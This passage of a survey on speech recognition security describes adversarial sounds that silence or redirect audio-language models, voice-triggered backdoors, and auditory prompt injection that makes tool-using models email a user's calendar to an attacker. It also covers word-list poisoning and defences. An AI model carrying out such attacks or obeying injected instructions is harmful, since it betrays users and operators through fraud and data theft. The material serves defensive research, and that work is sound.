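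Compression may also contribute. A 0.64-second sound becomes 32 vectors in Whisper, 16 in Qwen2-Audio and about six in Granite-Speech, so the attacker has fewer positions to work with in the last two models.

### Why beam search protected Granite-Speech

With greedy decoding, the sound only has to make the end marker more probable than any other first token. Beam search also explores other beginnings and compares the finished transcripts. Ma and colleagues used Granite-Speech's default scoring, which favours longer transcripts, and think this preference explains much of the difference.

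Suppose the score is the average log probability per token. If the end marker has a probability of 60%, the empty transcript scores −0.51. A ten-token sentence might start with a token at 20% and continue with nine tokens at 95% each. Its average is −0.21, so it scores higher than the empty transcript, even though the whole sentence has a probability of only about 13%.

This can't be the whole explanation if Qwen2-Audio used the same scoring, because beam search did not protect that model at all. Perhaps the sound made the end marker almost certain for Qwen2-Audio but only likely for Granite-Speech.

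Beam search did not give Granite-Speech good transcripts either. Under the 3.2-second sound, 46% of them were empty, but the average length was 16.2 words, close to the normal 17.8, so the non-empty transcripts must have averaged about 30 words. Ma and colleagues saw the model invent and repeat phrases when the sound failed to silence it.

### Other prompts and other languages

Ma and colleagues computed the sound for Qwen2-Audio on English audiobooks with a prompt asking for a transcript. They then tried it on five languages and with two other prompts. The table shows the share of recordings silenced:

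| Prompt | English | French | German | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the speech | 100% | 92.0% | 74.0% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| Translate it into French | 100% | 92.0% | 58.7% | 88.9% | 99.8% |
| Identify the speaker's gender | 100% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 92.6% | 77.9% |

Changing the prompt evidently doesn't reliably block the attack. The sound transferred to other tasks much better than the Whisper-medium sound did, but it was also five times as long and had no loudness limit, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

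### Overriding the text prompt

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues prompted Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French and computed a sound to make it transcribe the English instead. The sound cut the share of output in French from 80.8% to 0.2%. The WER against the English words was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% that the model achieves when asked to transcribe. The same sound also cut Chinese output from 63.0% to zero when the model was prompted to translate into Chinese, although that prompt was not used to compute the sound. A quieter sound worked nearly as well on the French prompt, leaving 1.5% of the output in French.

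This sound seems to have changed the output language more than the task. If a model translating English speech into French switches its output to English, the result is a transcript. Ma and colleagues' own follow-up supports this reading. They asked the model for the speaker's gender, with the answer in French. With the sound, the model still got the gender right 91.5% of the time, almost the same as without it, but the share of its answers in English rose from 17.8% to 95.3%.

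A second version of the attack, which used human transcripts as target texts instead of transcripts written by Qwen2-Audio itself, did override the task. It was about as effective as the first against the translation prompts, leaving 0.8% of the output in French, but it lowered accuracy on the gender question from 91.7% to 55.6%. In many cases the model wrote out the speech instead of answering the question.

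### Silencing only some speakers

Ma and colleagues also computed sounds that silence Qwen2-Audio only when the speaker belongs to a chosen group. The target output is the end marker for recordings from that group and the model's normal transcript for all others. The same sound precedes every recording, so the attacker does not need to know who will speak.

The "quiet" column below gives the results with the amplitude limited to 2% of the maximum. The last column shows what happened to the speech that the attack was supposed to leave alone, using character error rate for Chinese and WER for everything else:

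| Aim | Target group silenced | Target group silenced, quiet sound | Error rate for the other group, before and during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence women, keep men | 92.2% | 85.4% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| Silence men, keep women | 71.2% | 68.4% | 4.5% → 6.6% |
| Silence English, keep French | 85.4% | 21.6% | 10.3% → 12.6% |
| Silence French, keep English | 62.1% | 32.5% | 5.6% → 19.0% |
| Silence English, keep Chinese | 85.4% | 18.1% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
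| Silence Chinese, keep English | 92.6% | 63.7% | 5.6% → 14.9% |

The loud sounds were fairly selective, but the attack aimed at women's voices also silenced 14.7% of the men's recordings. Selecting by language depended heavily on loudness, and the quiet sounds failed to silence most of the English and French speech they targeted.

The effect of the gender-targeted sounds varied with the gender the model assigned to the voice. When Qwen2-Audio rated a speaker as more likely to be male, the sound aimed at women left more of the transcript intact. An attack like this could be hard to notice, because a developer who tests the system with voices it doesn't target would see mostly normal transcripts.

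### How much of this is new

Most of these attacks do not depend on a large language model. Whisper also has an end marker. Carlini and Wagner had already made DeepSpeech, a CTC system without an end marker, output nothing, although they made a separate change for each recording. Selective muting is new, but Ma and colleagues didn't try it on Whisper. It may well be possible to silence Whisper by language too, because it has to identify the language before it transcribes.

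A sound can switch Whisper only between the two tasks it was trained for, whereas a general audio-language model can answer questions, change the language of its reply or produce a command for other software. The experiments cover only a small part of this range of tasks. Turning a translation into a transcript is a fairly modest change, since Qwen2-Audio already answered the French prompt in English 17.5% of the time without any attack.

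All these attacks also require the model's parameters, which anyone can download for Qwen2-Audio, Granite-Speech and Whisper. To attack a closed commercial service, an attacker would have to rely on sounds made with another model, and the silencing sounds did not transfer even between sizes of Whisper. Ma and colleagues did not test black-box attacks.

### Noise played through a loudspeaker

The attacks so far alter a digital file. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, also played noise at Qwen2-Audio across a room. To damage transcription, they computed noise that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value:

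maximise ‖Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x)‖, while the peak of δ stays below a limit

This objective does not involve the language model. The researchers computed the noise on 100 four-second clips from audiobooks and first tested it digitally on 2,000 clips. When the noise peaked at 10% of the maximum amplitude, the WER was 55%, compared with 21% for random noise with a similar peak. At 1%, the WER was 28% with the computed noise and 21% with random noise.

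Random noise gave the same error rate at both levels, although one was ten times as strong as the other, probably because of how the transcripts were scored. Sadasivan and colleagues compared each transcript with the one Qwen2-Audio produced for the clean clip, and the model sometimes adds a phrase such as "The transcript is". On a clip of a few words, that phrase alone can push the error rate above 100%. Part of the 21% probably reflects changes in wording rather than misheard speech, so the gap between the two kinds of noise is more informative than either figure.

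They also measured the perplexity of each transcript given the audio, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words it produced. They counted an attack as successful if the perplexity was higher than for 99% of clean clips. The stronger noise succeeded on 62.8% of clips and random noise on 17.2%. A defender who used the same threshold to detect attacks would catch 63% of the attacked clips, with false alarms on 1% of clean clips and 17% of clips with random noise.

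In the room test, a laptop played the noise together with 25 audiobook clips, and a phone recorded the result. Qwen2-Audio transcribed each recording four times. The average perplexity was 14.1 under attack, 3.0 with random noise and about 1 without noise. Instructing the model to ignore background noise lowered the perplexity under attack only to 12.0. The model transcribed one sentence, about a cabin that had been a man's hermitage, as "His cabin was to perimeters until the winter snows came."

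The attack works through the air, but the size of its effect there is uncertain because Sadasivan and colleagues give no WER for the room test. They also did not test a conventional recogniser. The noise acts on an encoder based on Whisper-large-v3, so Whisper could be just as vulnerable.

### Compression as a defence

Sadasivan and colleagues computed another kind of noise that contains no speech but makes Qwen2-Audio write a chosen text, such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The aim is to wake a voice assistant or give it a command. In the experiment, the model only produced the text and had no access to a calendar or bank account.

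As a digital file, the noise worked every time. Through the air, it failed completely at first and then succeeded in ten out of ten runs once the researchers had computed it to withstand the distortions of playback. They then tried to remove the effect of the "Hey Qwen" noise by processing the audio before it reached the model:

| Treatment | Attack succeeds, digital file | Attack succeeds, recorded through the air |
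|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the sampling rate by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The most effective treatment is EnCodec, a neural audio codec that compresses sound into a code and then rebuilds it. This discards detail that listeners would hardly miss, including much of a carefully computed perturbation.

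However, the test covers only one wake phrase, and an attack counted as successful only if the model output that phrase correctly. Noise meant only to spoil a transcript could be harder to neutralise, because any error is enough, and Sadasivan and colleagues did not test EnCodec against it. They also point out that an attacker who knows about the compression could prepare for it.

### Attacks that survive compression

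Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, developed such an attack. Like AudioShield, it changes the compact code of a recording instead of the waveform. It does so for one recording and one known model at a time, with a specific text t as the goal:

minimise the average over b of Loss(f(C_b(D(E(x) + δ))), t), while every component of δ stays below a limit

E and D are EnCodec's encoder and decoder, f is the audio-language model, and C_b is compression at bitrate b with Opus, a codec used for internet calls. Because a codec is designed to preserve what its code describes, changes to the code are more likely to survive compression than changes to the waveform.

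For comparison, Roh and colleagues gave an attack on the waveform the same preparation for compression and the same overall strength. In one test, the recordings were 50 spoken banking requests, and the goal was to make Qwen2-Audio produce a reply chosen by the attacker, such as the confirmation of a transfer:

| Compression, at 64 to 192 kilobits per second | Change to the code succeeds | Change to the waveform succeeds |
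|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80–88% | 22–26% |
| MP3 | 74–90% | 22–24% |
| AAC | 2% | 0% |

The attack survived MP3 compression even though the attacker had not prepared for it. The reason seems to be that the change made through the code had about 88% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs preserve the most detail, compared with 70% for the change made to the waveform.

For speech, AAC compression almost completely stopped the attack on Qwen2-Audio and one other model, but the attack still succeeded on 54–66% of the banking requests with Qwen2.5-Omni. Lower bitrates also weakened the attack, with success on Qwen2.5-Omni falling from 82% at 128 kilobits per second to 36% at 16.

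These results suggest that ordinary compression is an unreliable defence. Roh and colleagues tested Opus, MP3 and AAC, mostly at much higher bitrates, so their results do not directly overturn the earlier finding about EnCodec. The attack was purely digital, and recordings made for one of the three models did not work on the other two.

Roh and colleagues also criticise *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, whose reusable perturbation acts on the encoder's internal vectors. In their view, an attacker would have to modify the running model to apply it, which is much harder than uploading a file.

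### Making the decoder run on

An attacker can also try to prolong the output by making the end marker improbable at every step. The decoder then continues until it reaches its output limit, and the operator pays for every extra token. LLM-based recognisers and Whisper both sometimes fall into loops without an attacker, so an attacker could plausibly cause this failure.

*SlothSpeech* (2023) describes an early attack that prolongs the output of three conventional recognisers. Small changes to the audio increased transcription time by up to 4,000%. One of the models, Speech2Text, reached its maximum output length on every altered recording. Whisper was the most resistant of the three.

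A similar attack works on speech language models that hold conversations. In one test in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), the attack succeeded 84% of the time, and the model produced about 950 tokens on average. When the researchers removed the part of the attack's objective that suppresses the end marker, the success rate fell to 12% and the average output to 289 tokens.

There seem to be no published results for attacks that prolong the output of an LLM-based recogniser while it is transcribing speech. Results from conversational models may not carry over, because a long answer to a question is normal, whereas a transcript has to follow the recording. However, each extra token takes more computation when the decoder has billions of parameters.

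The damage from prolonged output depends largely on the output limit, which developers often set generously. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. A recogniser can use a tighter limit than a chatbot because the length of the recording indicates how much text to expect. Ten seconds of English conversation contain about 40 words, so a transcript of several hundred is almost certainly wrong. CTC systems have a built-in limit based on the length of the recording.

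### Backdoors triggered by a voice

An attacker who can tamper with a model before its release can make unaltered speech trigger an attack. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuned several models to output "I am hacked" whenever one particular actress spoke and to transcribe everyone else normally. On new recordings of her voice, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in Whisper-medium, 97.0% in Parakeet (here a CTC system), and 77.4% and 92.4% in two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, a general audio-language model. It therefore does not require a large language model, and it was more selective without one. On one set of recordings by other people, the two Qwen models produced the phrase for 26% and 19% of clips, while Whisper and Parakeet never did. For four other target voices, the backdoor worked only 50% to 68% of the time in Whisper-medium. In another test, Whisper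 added a request for a bank transfer to the actress's words, and language-model agents that received the altered transcripts made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. Further training on clean speech nearly eliminated the backdoor from Whisper, where it then worked at most 2.3% of the time for the two voices tested. After training on the same clean data, the smaller Qwen model still responded to one voice 19% of the time and to the other 46%, and only training data that included the target's own voice removed the backdoor completely for both.

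## Speech and context treated as instructions

If a recogniser can follow instructions, an attacker can put one in its input, and the model may obey it instead of processing it as data. This is called prompt injection. The instruction may be plain speech, a sound computed to have a similar effect, or text that an application supplies as context. Ordinary words may work without the model parameters needed to make a silencing sound or the access before release needed to plant a backdoor.

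### One request, three recognisers

Suppose a caller says in German "Das Abendessen ist um acht" (dinner is at eight) and adds in English "please translate this into English". A correct transcript contains both sentences as spoken.

A CTC recogniser can only spell sounds, so it may misspell the request but cannot carry it out.

Whisper can transcribe or translate speech, and a special token sets which it does. During training, this token determined whether the target was a transcript or a translation, whatever the speaker said. Whisper should therefore transcribe a spoken request for translation like any other sentence. Raina and Gales had to compute a sound to override the token.

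In an LLM-based recogniser, the typed prompt and the audio vectors share one sequence. A well-trained connector also places spoken words close to the language model's own vectors for those words, so a spoken "please translate" can resemble the same words typed by a user. Given German speech, the decoder could then plausibly start a transcript with "Das" or an English translation with "Dinner". Once it has written "Dinner", it is even more likely to continue in English.

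Developers can put special tokens around the audio to mark it as data, but the model still has to learn what they mean.

### What training rewards

Voice assistants are meant to obey spoken instructions. *Voxtral* (2025) describes how Mistral trained its audio-language model to follow spoken as well as typed instructions by converting typed requests into synthetic speech. Training on synthetic voices alone led the model to often transcribe requests from real speakers, especially those with accents, instead of responding to them. *LLaSO* (2025), a framework for research on speech models, includes training prompts that tell the model to carry out any command in the audio. A model trained this way has to distinguish requests addressed to it from requests that are only part of the recording.

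A speech recogniser can follow instructions without a pretrained language model. *Instruction-Following Speech Recognition* (2023), from Apple and MIT, describes a conventional encoder-decoder trained from scratch to follow simple typed instructions, such as transcribing the first half of a recording and then stopping.

A language model tuned to be helpful may change a text even when its only instruction is to repeat it. *SpeechMapper* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the correct transcripts of audiobook recordings and asked for exact copies. Most were right, but nine outputs had a word error rate (WER) above 200% because the model had corrected the text or continued it, for example by completing a biblical passage. The test used no audio, so misheard sounds cannot explain the errors.

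Models are also less reliable with spoken instructions than with typed ones. *Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) compared requests recorded by people with the same requests in writing, across nine tasks and 11 languages. For transcription, Phi-4-Multimodal's WER rose from 16.7% with typed requests to 332% with spoken ones, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose only from 12.6% to 17.1%.

Phi-4-Multimodal's failures do not mean it is safe from spoken injection. Its WER of 332% means it inserted at least 2.3 words for every word in the reference, so it was doing something other than transcribing. The requests were also genuine ones that the models were supposed to follow, so the results do not show how often a model obeys an unwanted request in the middle of a recording. There seem to be no published rates for this in ordinary use.

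### Instructions hidden in sound

An attacker can also compute a sound that steers the model without containing an audible command. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has the model's parameters but cannot see or change the user's request. The attacker can alter a recording that the user later uploads, or speak in a meeting that an assistant is processing.

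The altered recording x̂ has to work with many possible requests c:

minimise the average over c of Loss(f(x̂, c), t), while x̂ still sounds like the original

Here f is the model and t is the text the attacker wants in its reply. The text may be harmful in itself, such as a link to a fraudulent website, or it may be an instruction that the model then acts on. Another term shifts the model's attention from the user's request to the audio. The changes to the audio resemble room echo, which listeners are less likely to notice than added noise.

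Chen and colleagues attacked 13 general audio-language models and tested each altered recording with 100 requests that they had not used to create it. The aims included making the model refuse the request, deny that it could hear the audio, or give false information. Averaged over the models, the attack produced the intended behaviour in 84% to 94% of trials, depending on the aim. It succeeded much less often on SpeechGPT (15% to 42%), which represents sound with only 1,000 symbols and so left the attacker less room for fine adjustments.

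The attack also worked on models with access to tools such as web search and email, with average success rates of 79% to 96%. In a test on only the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip succeeded 58% of the time, and altering 30 seconds succeeded 89% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral. Success rates ranged from 52% to 98% on two models whose close relatives are public. They ranged from 14% to 65% on Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder as the public model used for the attack but a different language model. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers sent only recordings that had already succeeded on the public model. They also acknowledge that the attack does not transfer well between unrelated families of models.

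Warning the model with a prompt that included examples of injected audio lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points for most attack aims. When the researchers asked the model to check its own reply against the user's request, it flagged only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. It nearly always missed attacks that made it refuse the request, probably because a polite refusal looks like a normal reply.

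They also tested an adapted version of WaveGuard, which did little better than guessing. The original compares transcripts before and after each transformation, but their version compares the model's output probabilities, so the result does not show that WaveGuard would fail on a system that only transcribes.

The best defence was a classifier that compared the model's attention to the audio with its attention to the user's request. It found 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. An attacker who knew about the classifier could shift the model's attention less. The classifier then found only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

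### How context helps with names

An application often knows something about what a speaker will say. It may have a list of contacts, the topic of a meeting or the earlier turns of a conversation. With context Z, the odds between two candidate transcripts become

P(a | X, Z) / P(b | X, Z) = [P(X | a) / P(X | b)] × [P(a | Z) / P(b | Z)]

In the earlier example, the prior favoured "dinner is at eight" over "dinner is at Nate's" by 20 to 1. Suppose a contact list that includes Nate changes this to 2 to 1 in favour of "Nate's". If context affects what the speaker says but not how the words sound, we can multiply these odds by the odds from the audio. When a speaker says "Nate's" and noisy audio favours it by 5 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for the right name. If another speaker says "eight" and the audio favours it by only 1.5 to 1, the list shifts the combined odds to 4 to 3 for "Nate's",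 which is wrong.

*ContextASR-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit on synthetic speech full of names and technical terms. On the English single-speaker recordings, Whisper-large-v3 missed 39.9% of these terms. FireRedASR missed 69.1% without a large language model and 32.7% with one, though the second version is also over seven times as large. Kimi-Audio, a general model, missed 19.5% with no context, 18.6% when the prompt gave the subject area, and 8.0% when it listed the terms.

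Two other models missed even fewer terms but ignored much of the audio. With the list, Baichuan-Audio missed only 4.6% of the terms, but its overall WER was 7.5%, compared with 2.9% for Kimi-Audio. Wang and colleagues found that Baichuan-Audio sometimes wrote out the listed terms and little else. Every listed term occurred in the recording, so copying the list improved its score on terms. With a wrong list, the same behaviour would add terms to the transcript that nobody had said.

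### Wrong words in the list

Conventional recognisers can use word lists too. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, added two such mechanisms to Whisper-large-v2. In the first, extra attention layers select the single most relevant entry at each step, or none, so the other entries have no influence on that step. The second adds every entry to the decoder's vocabulary as if it were one token. Huber and Waibel compared both with three models that receive the list as text in the prompt. The table gives the error rate on the rare words themselves, for speech from YouTube:

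| System | No list | Correct words only | Correct words and 250 others | 250 wrong words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, entry selection | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 50.1% |
| Whisper, added vocabulary | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 48.9% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% | 59.5% |

Adding irrelevant words to the list removed much of its benefit for the recognisers built on large language models, but hardly any for the two versions of Whisper. The recognisers built on language models also did better when a word appeared near the beginning of the list, while order made no difference to Whisper. Someone who can add entries to the top of a shared list could therefore make the real names less effective without deleting them.

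Across the four test sets, a list of only wrong words never raised the overall WER of the three prompted models by more than 0.6 percentage points. It raised WER more for Whisper with the added vocabulary, from 13.5% to 16.0% on earnings calls. Most of the extra errors were insertions of listed words that nobody had said. The dedicated mechanisms were better at finding the right entry in a long list, but not always better at rejecting a list that didn't contain it.

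Other systems have similar limits. In *CMT-LLM* (2025), a recogniser for overlapping speakers had a higher word error rate with a list of more than 300 words than with no list. *CLAR* (2026) describes a system that searches for likely terms before prompting the recogniser. On a difficult set of Mandarin names, wrongly chosen terms seem to have raised the character error rate on other words from 0.76% to 1.03%.

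Filtering the word list can help. Huber and Waibel used Qwen3-Omni to check whether each listed word occurred in the recording, and removed the words it did not detect. On earnings calls with 250 irrelevant words in the list, this cut Qwen3-ASR's error rate on rare words from 15.7% to 12.0%, close to the 11.3% it achieved with a perfect list. However, the method needs a separate query for every word and recording, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long.

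These irrelevant words were chosen at random. An attacker would more likely fill the list with words that sound like the ones they want to replace.

### Misleading conversations

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR*, came closer to that case. They created 250 Mandarin requests, each containing a name or specialist term, and gave the recogniser five different versions of the preceding exchange. In some versions, a similar-sounding wrong term replaced the right one. The table shows how often the transcript contained the right term when the history was supplied as text:

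| Earlier exchange | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Omni, fine-tuned | Step-Audio-2-mini | Step-Audio-2-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 76.8% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
| Unrelated topic | 68.4% | 76.4% | 63.2% | 70.8% |
| Same topic, term not mentioned | 74.0% | 83.2% | 63.2% | 76.0% |
| Right term | 95.6% | 97.2% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Wrong term, then corrected | 96.0% | 98.4% | 90.0% | 97.6% |
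| Wrong term, then repeated | 67.6% | 77.2% | 52.8% | 77.4% |

Step-Audio-2-mini did more than 14 percentage points worse with an uncorrected wrong term in its history than with no history. This can happen without an attacker, because an assistant that misrecognises a name may repeat it in its reply, which makes the same error more likely in the next turn. Many of the wrong terms were homophones of the right ones, so the audio is often not enough to tell them apart. In that case the first factor in the odds is close to 1, and the choice of term depends on the context.

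Fine-tuning on about 873,000 examples, including unrelated and wrong histories, removed nearly all of the harm. The training and test conversations used different terms but came from the same generation process, so the improvement may be smaller on real conversations.

Another training method gave similar protection. In *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on histories transcribed by Whisper, errors included, and sometimes left the history out. They then trained it to prefer correct transcripts in cases where it had failed. Irrelevant context raised this model's WER only from 5.17% to 5.63%.

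A recogniser that ignores context cannot be misled by it, but also gains nothing from accurate context. Piskala (2025), in *PROFASR-BENCH*, tested Whisper-small on synthetic professional speech with different text prompts. Its WER was 9.98% with no prompt, 9.95% when the prompt named the wrong subject, and 9.92% when the prompt was the correct transcript. The wrong prompts were mild, such as a statement that financial speech was about cooking. But even the correct transcript barely reduced the WER, so Whisper-small was evidently making almost no use of the prompt.

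### Recognisers with a narrow instruction channel

Restricting a recogniser to transcription reduces what an injected instruction can achieve but does not remove the problem. According to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report*, Qwen3-ASR is trained to ignore instructions but can still use the prompt as background knowledge. The model therefore has to distinguish a useful name from a command.

Kuang and colleagues found that this training can fail. They tested Qwen3-ASR on the same recordings with a normal prompt and with a prompt containing a conflicting instruction, and collected 800 failures that their detector attributed to the instruction. They collected another 800 in which the instruction was in the audio. They also collected 800 failures with spoken instructions from GLM-ASR-Nano, which has no documented way to receive text instructions, so a model can be vulnerable to spoken instructions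 even if it doesn't accept written ones. The researchers set a quota of 800 for each group, so these counts don't measure how vulnerable each model is.

Alibaba's Qwen-Audio recognisers take the opposite approach and accept many controls in one prompt. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* describes a version that takes two lists of expected terms, one high-priority and one low-priority. The developers trained it on misleading histories and used reinforcement learning to reward it for recognising terms from the context and penalise it for inserting terms the speaker had not said. This training addresses misleading names more directly than hostile commands.

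The mechanisms that Huber and Waibel added to Whisper separate instructions from data more strictly than a text prompt does. A list entry enters through dedicated layers and can only make certain words more likely. If an attacker added the entry "translate everything", the worst direct result would be those two words appearing in the transcript. A language model that receives the same list as ordinary text could, in principle, treat the entry as a command.

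Developers could build a similar separation into an LLM-based recogniser by selecting the task with a fixed token, as Whisper does, and training the model to transcribe many spoken commands literally. They could also compare the final transcript with one from a CTC decoder on the same encoder. Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR already has such a decoder for other purposes. A translated sentence or a missing passage would make the two transcripts differ greatly, though a single replaced name might not.

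### From a wrong transcript to a harmful action

If someone in a recorded meeting says "send the calendar to this address", a dedicated recogniser that treats the sentence as an instruction or leaves it out will produce a wrong transcript. That error can matter a great deal in a medical or legal record, but the recogniser has no means of sending the calendar.

A perfect transcript can still lead to harm if software passes it to an agent with access to email, because the agent may treat words in it as an instruction from its user. A CTC recogniser would pass on the same words, so this risk depends on the agent and not on the recogniser's decoder. If a language model corrects the transcript first, that model could also treat the words as an instruction.

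An audio-language model with tools both interprets a recording and acts on it. Chen and colleagues tested an attack meant to make three such models look up the user's calendar and email its contents to someone else. It succeeded 95% of the time with Ultravox and 83% with Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% with Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The model itself generated these confirmation requests, so different attack audio might suppress them. A confirmation step enforced by separate software would not depend on the hijacked model.

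## Language models that correct finished transcripts

In generative error correction, a language model rewrites a speech recogniser's output, working from the recogniser's best transcript or from a list of candidates. Some developers use a general model without further training, perhaps with a few solved examples in the prompt. Others fine-tune a model on candidate lists paired with correct transcripts.

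### Combining candidates

Suppose a speaker says "dinner at Nate's is at eight" and the recogniser offers two candidates:

- dinner at Nate's is at ate
- dinner at eights is at eight

Each candidate has one wrong word out of six, so a model that can only choose one of them leaves a word error rate (WER) of at least 17%. But every correct word appears somewhere in the list, so a corrector can take "Nate's" from the first candidate and "eight" from the second.

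Researchers compare correctors against two limits. The N-best oracle is the error rate from always picking the best candidate, which is 17% in this example. The compositional oracle is the lowest error rate achievable using words from anywhere in the list, which is zero here.

*HyPoradise* (2023) supplied an open collection of candidate lists for training and testing correctors. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Based Generative Error Correction*, used it in a public challenge, with about 317,000 training pairs from sources such as audiobooks, phone calls and noisy recordings. They reported these results for lists produced by Whisper:

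| Method | WER on test data |
|---|---|
| Whisper's first choice | 11.82% |
| T5 (750 million parameters) chooses a candidate | 9.74% |
| N-best oracle | 9.32% |
| T5 rewrites the transcript | 9.05% |
| LLaMA2 (7 billion parameters) rewrites the transcript | 8.33% |

The two T5 rows are the most informative because they compare choosing from the list with rewriting, using models of the same type and size. Rewriting did better than even the best possible choice from the list.

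A corrector can also write words that appear in no candidate. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers. One speaker said there were only about twenty people at an information evening. The Frisian word for "only" is "mar", but the five candidates had "mat", "moat" or "hat". GPT-5.1 wrote "mar" and got the rest of the sentence right.

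GPT-5.1 lowered the WER on the public test set from 13.5% to 8.9%, below the N-best oracle of 9.6%. When it could only select one of the recogniser's candidates, the WER was 12.1%. The CTC recogniser's misspellings probably helped, since "mat" still records most of the sound of "mar".

However, GPT-5.1 fixed only 1,751 errors on this test set, left 2,115 and introduced 422 new ones. The open model Qwen3-8B hardly helped, leaving 97% of the sentences unchanged even after fine-tuning.

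### How a correct name disappears

Now suppose the speaker says "dinner is at Nate's" and the recogniser writes exactly that. The corrector has only the written word, so the odds it needs are

P(eight | "Nate's" written) / P(Nate's | "Nate's" written) = [P("Nate's" written | eight) / P("Nate's" written | Nate's)] × [P(eight) / P(Nate's)]

The last factor is the prior, which in the earlier examples favoured "eight" by 20 to 1. The factor before it depends on how often the recogniser confuses the two words.

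Suppose the surrounding words make "eight" 20 times as likely as "Nate's", but the recogniser has written "Nate's". On a clear recording, the recogniser might write "Nate's" 90% of the time when someone says it and 1% of the time when someone says "eight". Combining these figures with the context gives odds of 4.5 to 1 for "Nate's", so the corrector should keep the name. In a noisy room, the figures might be 60% and 12%, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for "eight", so the corrector should change it. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a corrector that assumes a noisy room will replace correct names in transcripts of clear recordings.

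*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a case in which a corrector changed the correct word "teased" to "asked". Forms of "ask" occurred 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only seven times. When the prompt also included the recogniser's confidence in its words, the corrector kept "teased".

Confidence scores supply some of the missing information about the recording, but they are not fully reliable. For one set of speakers, the corrector tried to change 53% of the low-confidence sentences. It improved 24% of them and made 12% worse.

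### What the text leaves out

If two different sentences produce the same candidate list, a text-only corrector cannot tell which one the speaker said and can only choose the more likely one. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that GPT-4's corrections brought transcripts closer to the reference in meaning but no closer in sound, which suggests that GPT-4 was replacing words with more probable ones that sounded about the same.

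Other documents sometimes contain the information a language model needs to correct a transcript. In recordings of a Swiss parliament, Whisper turned the surname "Alberucci" into "Alba Rutschi". General knowledge of language would not reliably restore the name, so *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from the official summaries of each session. The paper also tested GPT-4.1, which lowered the overall error rate but repeatedly changed verb forms that were already correct.

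Other designs give the corrector information about the sound. RobustGER, from 2024, estimates the noise from the candidates, because they tend to vary more when the audio is poor. Whispering LLaMA, from 2023, feeds acoustic features into the language model along with the candidates.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, examined what the audio changes. They split the effect of a correction into three parts:

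WER before − WER after = 100 × (repaired words − damaged words + insertions removed) / N

N is again the number of words in the reference. If a corrector introduces as many errors as it fixes, WER stays the same, so the average alone can hide many new errors.

They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct its own first drafts and the transcripts of a separate recogniser, with and without the recording. The table shows the share of error-free transcripts to which Gemini added at least one error:

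| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Other recogniser, text only | Other recogniser, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

In one medical draft transcript, the text-only corrector changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Given the recording as well, Gemini left the phrase unchanged. Some of the changes counted as damage were harmless differences in spelling.

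On medical dictation, the separate recogniser, Whisper-large-v3-turbo, had a word error rate of 16.06%. Text-only correction left the rate almost unchanged at 16.11%, so new errors had cancelled the repairs. Correction with audio lowered it to 14.54%.

The prompts also differed, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the audio. The text-only prompts had stricter instructions to leave doubtful words unchanged, which should have reduced damage, so the audio probably explains most of the lower damage. The stricter instructions may explain part of the difference in repairs.

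Audio does not help every model. Voxtral-Small rarely edited transcripts when it had no audio, and adding the recording did not consistently reduce damage. GPT Audio, given both the recording and the transcript, raised the word error rate by more than eight percentage points on two of the three collections.

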